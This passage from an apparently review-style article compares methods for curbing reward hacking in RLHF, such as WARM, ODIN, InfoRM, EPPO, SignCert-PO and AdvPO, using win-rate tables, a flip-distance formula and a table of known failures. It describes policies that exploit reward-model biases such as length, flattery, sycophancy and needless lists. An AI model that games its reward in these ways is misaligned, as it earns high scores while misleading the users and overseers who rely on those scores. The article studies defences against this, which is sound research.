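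| Opponent | Helpfulness: EPPO wins / loses | Harmlessness: EPPO wins / loses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 76% / 7% | 78% / 10% |
| Standard, with length penalty | 69% / 9% | 52% / 18% |
| Standard, with KL penalty | 59% / 11% | 46% / 21% |
| Ensemble, mean score | 64% / 9% | 66% / 11% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 48% / 15% | 63% / 13% |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 59% / 10% | 64% / 12% |
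| WARM | 56% / 11% | 57% / 15% |
| ODIN | 61% / 11% | 44% / 22% |
| InfoRM | 40% / 21% | 48% / 20% |

EPPO beat every alternative, but by a smaller margin when the opponent used a repaired reward model. The tests did not compare the repairs directly with each other, so these margins rank them only indirectly. InfoRM came closest to EPPO on helpfulness, and ODIN came closest on harmlessness. On both measures, WARM came closer than the mean of a five-model ensemble, while running only one reward model.

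A policy trained with a standard reward model and a tuned KL penalty did about as well against EPPO as the WARM policy did on helpfulness, and it did better on harmlessness. This weakens the case for the repairs, but a fairer test would give the repaired reward models the same penalty, since Coste and colleagues found that ensembles worked best with a small one.

Another reason for caution is that Miao and colleagues tuned EPPO's penalty for each model and task by trying eight values. They also confirmed GPT-4's verdicts with human judges and a second AI judge only for the comparisons with the KL and length penalties. Miao also led the work on InfoRM, the strongest repair on helpfulness.

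ODIN's results differ sharply between the two studies, so either study alone would give a misleading ranking of the methods. ODIN failed completely with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model but was competitive with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where WARM had no clear advantage over it. The studies also used different preference data, judges and training settings, so it's impossible to say which difference mattered.

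A third comparison used a gold reward model. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the advantage $A_j$, here simply a response's score minus its group's average. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how far the reward head's weights would have to move to flip the advantage's sign and so reverse its effect on the policy:

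$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}$$

Here $h_j$ is the reward model's representation of the response and $\bar h$ is the group's average representation. Training multiplies the advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of error to guard against. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but their distances from the average representation are 1 and 5. Their flip distances $\Delta_j$ are then 0.5 and 0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the response closer to the average keeps 80% of its advantage and the more distant one keeps none.

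On summaries and general instructions, SignCert-PO had the highest win rate under the gold model in most settings, ahead of a variance-penalised ensemble and AdvPO. Unlike AdvPO, it doesn't need the reward model's training data, which developers often lack when they use someone else's model.

In all three comparisons, the authors' own method came first, and it acts on the policy's training instead of the reward model. Researchers usually tune their own method most carefully, so the size of its lead means little. The results for the other methods are more informative because the authors had less reason to favour one over another.

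Shared biases remain a problem in newer tests. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that WARM, InfoRM and RRM did not remove an unwanted trait that was correlated with quality in the preference data.

### Combinations and trade-offs

Researchers have mostly combined a repaired reward model with a restraint on the policy. EPPO with a standard reward model won 61% of helpfulness comparisons against a policy trained with ODIN alone and lost 11%. When EPPO used ODIN's reward model instead, it won 67% and lost 8%. Against InfoRM, EPPO won 40% and lost 21% on its own, and won 46% and lost 17% when combined with InfoRM. Ono and colleagues combined SignCert-PO with methods that change the reward model, and Baldo and colleagues added their changing penalties to a retrained reward model.

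Fewer studies combine two repairs. WARM and ODIN would be a natural pair, because averaging can't remove a length bias that every run learns. Two studies tested both methods, but neither combined them.

| Method | Failure addressed | What developers must know or have in advance | Extra cost in training; in use | Strongest evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARM | Errors that differ between runs | Nothing about the bias | Several training runs; none | Higher gold reward and later collapse than an ensemble of the same two models | Biases that every run learns; decline in the second epoch for Fu and colleagues |
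| Prediction ensemble | Errors that members don't share | A suitable penalty weight, unless using the mean or minimum | Several training runs; every member scores every response | No overoptimisation in gold-reward tests with a small KL penalty | Habits that all members reward, such as needless lists |
| ODIN | Preference for length | That length is the bias | A second reward head; none | Human raters preferred its policies at equal length | Total collapse for Fu and colleagues |
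| RRM | Cues that don't depend on the prompt | Nothing about the bias | More training pairs; none | Strong results in the Adv-RM policy tests | Cues tied to the prompt, such as flattery |
| InfoRM | Information that doesn't help predict preferences | Nothing about the bias | An extra loss term; little | Closest to EPPO on helpfulness for Miao and colleagues | Cues that do predict preferences, such as length |
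| BiasReducer | Biases with a separable direction | A list of attributes to check | An encoder and a set of edits; none | Two policies became less wordy and less sycophantic | Side effects when a bias overlaps with quality |
| AdvPO | Unfamiliar responses | The reward model's training data and reference answers | One matrix; a short calculation | Beat PPO with the same reference answers on summaries, 55% to 39% | Exploits whose representation looks familiar |
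| PURM | Unreliable scores | A suitable penalty weight | A second output; an overlap calculation | Policy improved for 960 steps instead of 640 | Delayed decline; overrated responses with a small estimated spread |
| Adv-RM | High-scoring bad responses | A second reward model | Three times the computation of ordinary RLHF; none | Policy stayed better than its start for two to three times as many steps | Exploits that both reward models overrate |
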